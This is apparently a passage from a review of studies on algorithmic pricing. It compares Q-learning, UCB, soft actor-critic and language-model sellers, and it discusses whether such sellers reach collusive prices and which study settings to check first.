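UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to the estimated profit of prices it has rarely tried and charges the price with the highest total. Sellers pretrained with it earned more together than Q-learners did. But when Luo and colleagues added the random-start Q-learner to the list of strategies, it made up 48 per cent of the equilibrium mixture. It had been one of the worst of the Q-learning options, because most pretrained policies exploit it. The result for UCB therefore depends on excluding this crude strategy.

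For the language-model sellers, a strategy is a prompt. It may include a record of earlier play against a copy of the model, a robust Q-learning policy or tit for tat, and may also include a hint about how to adapt. The researchers built 24 such strategies from the small OpenAI models GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and analysed six that used GPT-5 mini. To limit the cost, they allowed only four prices and 50 rounds, or about half a day at 15-minute intervals.

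The equilibrium consists of two strategies. One has the record against tit for tat and a hint to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it. The other has the record against a robust Q-learner and no hint. Luo and colleagues describe these as two pure equilibria, but according to the payoff table, the sellers choose different strategies in equilibrium. If both use the strategy with the tit-for-tat record, each earns 0.29, and either would earn 0.31 by switching to the other strategy. These gains are about the size of the margins of error from 40 runs.

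A seller with no record and no hint mostly charged the competitive price. In an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues, by contrast, language models with similar prompts reached high prices. Luo and colleagues could not repeat that experiment because its models were no longer available. In their own study, high prices came from sellers who had been shown records of successful cooperation, so the evidence is about firms that would choose to supply such records. The seller with the tit-for-tat record sometimes restored cooperation after a long spell of competition by repeatedly offering the high price, a result that would be hard to get from simpler learners.

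*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) shows that the prices language models set depend heavily on the information they receive. The study used a harsher market, in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. A model that received the full price history, including its rival's prices, and set a price every round kept prices high against a copy of itself. A model that received only a summary of its own results and chose a probability distribution over prices every 25 rounds ended near the competitive price. In separate tests, asking for a distribution instead of a single price made little difference, while hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history made the most difference.

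Over 2,000 rounds, the second kind of seller took 71 to 72 per cent of the combined profit against each of four older learning algorithms, including Exp3 and UCB, mainly by undercutting them while they were still exploring. This advantage is specific to that horizon, since Exp3 and similar learners needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle when they played one another. A seller that keeps the full history can also lose to a fast learner. One such learner, which uses its rival's observed prices, took 71 per cent of the profit against it over 300 rounds by staying slightly cheaper. Bichler and colleagues did not solve the game in which sellers choose among all these programs, so their results show which program wins each pairing but not which one sellers would choose.

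### Choosing the settings of a learner

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) drop the pretraining, so both sellers start a Q-learning program from scratch. Each seller chooses three settings: the learning rate, the share of rounds in which the program tries a random price, and the weight it gives to future profit. With ten values for each setting, a seller has 1,000 options and the payoff table has a million cells. The researchers ran 40 simulations of 40,000 rounds each for every cell. This would have taken about 4,630 days on one processor, but they used many and finished in a week.

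The table has a single equilibrium, in which both sellers use a learning rate of 0.12, try a random price in 28 per cent of rounds and weight the next round's profit at 0.22. Their prices fluctuate and average slightly above the competitive level. In the pairs of settings with the highest profits, one program learns fast, experiments often and gives future profit a high weight, while the other learns slowly, experiments little and earns more. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that the steady high prices found in earlier studies require the designers to coordinate their settings, a practice they call *algorithm orchestration*. They worry especially about platforms that supply pricing programs to all their sellers.

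The first half of this is well supported. None of the 999 alternatives in the table does better for a seller with those settings, though the best of 1,000 averages of 40 runs will sometimes be best by luck. The claim about coordination is weaker. Calvano and colleagues' programs experiment less over time, and Carissimo and colleagues say that this is not a best response. But every program in Carissimo and colleagues' table experiments at a fixed rate, so the table doesn't test that claim. They also count any pair of settings that are not best responses to each other as explicit collusion. Two firms that carelessly kept the same default settings would fit that definition without any contact between them.

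### A faster learner

Q-learning learns slowly, which weakens the case for concern. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, addresses this with a newer method, soft actor-critic. Soft actor-critic uses neural networks, so a result at one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices, and it learns where further experiments are worthwhile. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the programs reached prices above the competitive level in about 50,000 rounds, which is 17 months if prices change every 15 minutes or nearly six years if they change every hour.

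Profits were modest. The index averaged about 30 per cent across 100 runs and ranged from 10 to 60, compared with Frick's figure of 40 per cent for random pricing. To test whether punishment sustained high prices, Frick froze the learned policies and made one seller switch for a single round to the most profitable reply to its rival's last price. The switch was unprofitable in 36 per cent of tests, and in the rest it usually gained a few hundredths of a per cent. The share of unprofitable switches was already 41 per cent after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the competitive level. This share does not measure collusion by itself, because switches also tend to be unprofitable when the outcome is near the competitive one.

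Sellers can also deviate in ways other than a single-round price cut. Of the single-round cuts that were unprofitable, 83 per cent were still unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five rounds, which is some reassurance. A rival with an entirely different program is a harder test. Frick places the study within the algorithm-choice game of den Boer and colleagues, as an analysis of what happens after both firms have committed to learning programs of this kind. The study does not show that a firm would choose soft actor-critic over Exp3 or a language model.

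### Where the studies disagree, and what to check first

These studies differ on whether rational sellers would end up with high prices, with answers from "barely" to "mostly". Much of the difference comes from how many rounds the payoffs cover and whether they include the learning, so these are the first things to check. In Luo and colleagues' Q-learning game, cutting the horizon from 10,000 to 3,000 rounds roughly halves the index. When Carissimo and colleagues scored only the final policies, the equilibrium moved to programs that experiment in 44 per cent of rounds and weight the next round's profit at 0.99. This scoring doesn't penalise experimenting, because it leaves out the profit lost during learning. Frick's 30 per cent comes from the last 5,000 of 50,000 rounds, so it also leaves out most of that loss. Converting rounds into months for the market in question helps, since 10,000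 rounds is three months for a seller who changes prices every 15 minutes and 27 years for one who changes them daily.

Luo and colleagues' 15 prices run from just below the competitive price to the monopoly price, and two sellers choosing among them at random would reach an index of about 50 per cent. That is higher than the index of any evenly spread Q-learning equilibrium in the table, so an index of 37 per cent is not by itself evidence of coordination. The comparison doesn't show that the learned policies are bad, because random pricers would be easy to exploit. UCB's 67 per cent is harder to explain without coordination.

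The markets also differ. Calvano, Luo, Frick, den Boer and their colleagues use a market in which a seller who is undercut keeps some customers. In Carissimo and colleagues' market, that seller loses all of them, so undercutting is more profitable. This difference probably explains part of the gap between Carissimo and colleagues' near-competitive equilibrium and the higher figures elsewhere, but no study has run both lists of strategies in both markets.

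The equilibrium also depends on which algorithms are on the list of strategies. Luo and colleagues built a separate table for each family of algorithms, except in one test, where adding a single Q-learner to the UCB list changed the equilibrium. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) observes that studies of language-model sellers typically match identical or nearly identical agents. A reader should check that the list includes at least one simple outsider, such as Exp3 or a seller that starts from scratch, before believing that high prices would survive if sellers chose their algorithms freely.

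A one-shot game also assumes that sellers choose their programs at the same time and keep them. In *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), Lamba and Zhuk model sellers who each commit to an algorithm for a while and take turns replacing it. Each seller can therefore respond to the program its rival is already running, and collusion is inevitable in every version of the model. In Carissimo and colleagues' study, sellers choose at the same time and end up close to competition. Which assumption fits depends on how easily a firm can work out what program its rival is using.

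The payoffs also assume that each seller faces the same rival for the whole period. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) tested whether this matters in a pre-registered experiment that randomly assigned learning agents to keep one partner or to be rematched among several. Agents that kept the same partner learned higher prices, even in a version where no policy could retaliate. On a real platform the operator decides which sellers compete, so a payoff table estimated from fixed pairs may overstate prices where sellers keep facing new rivals.
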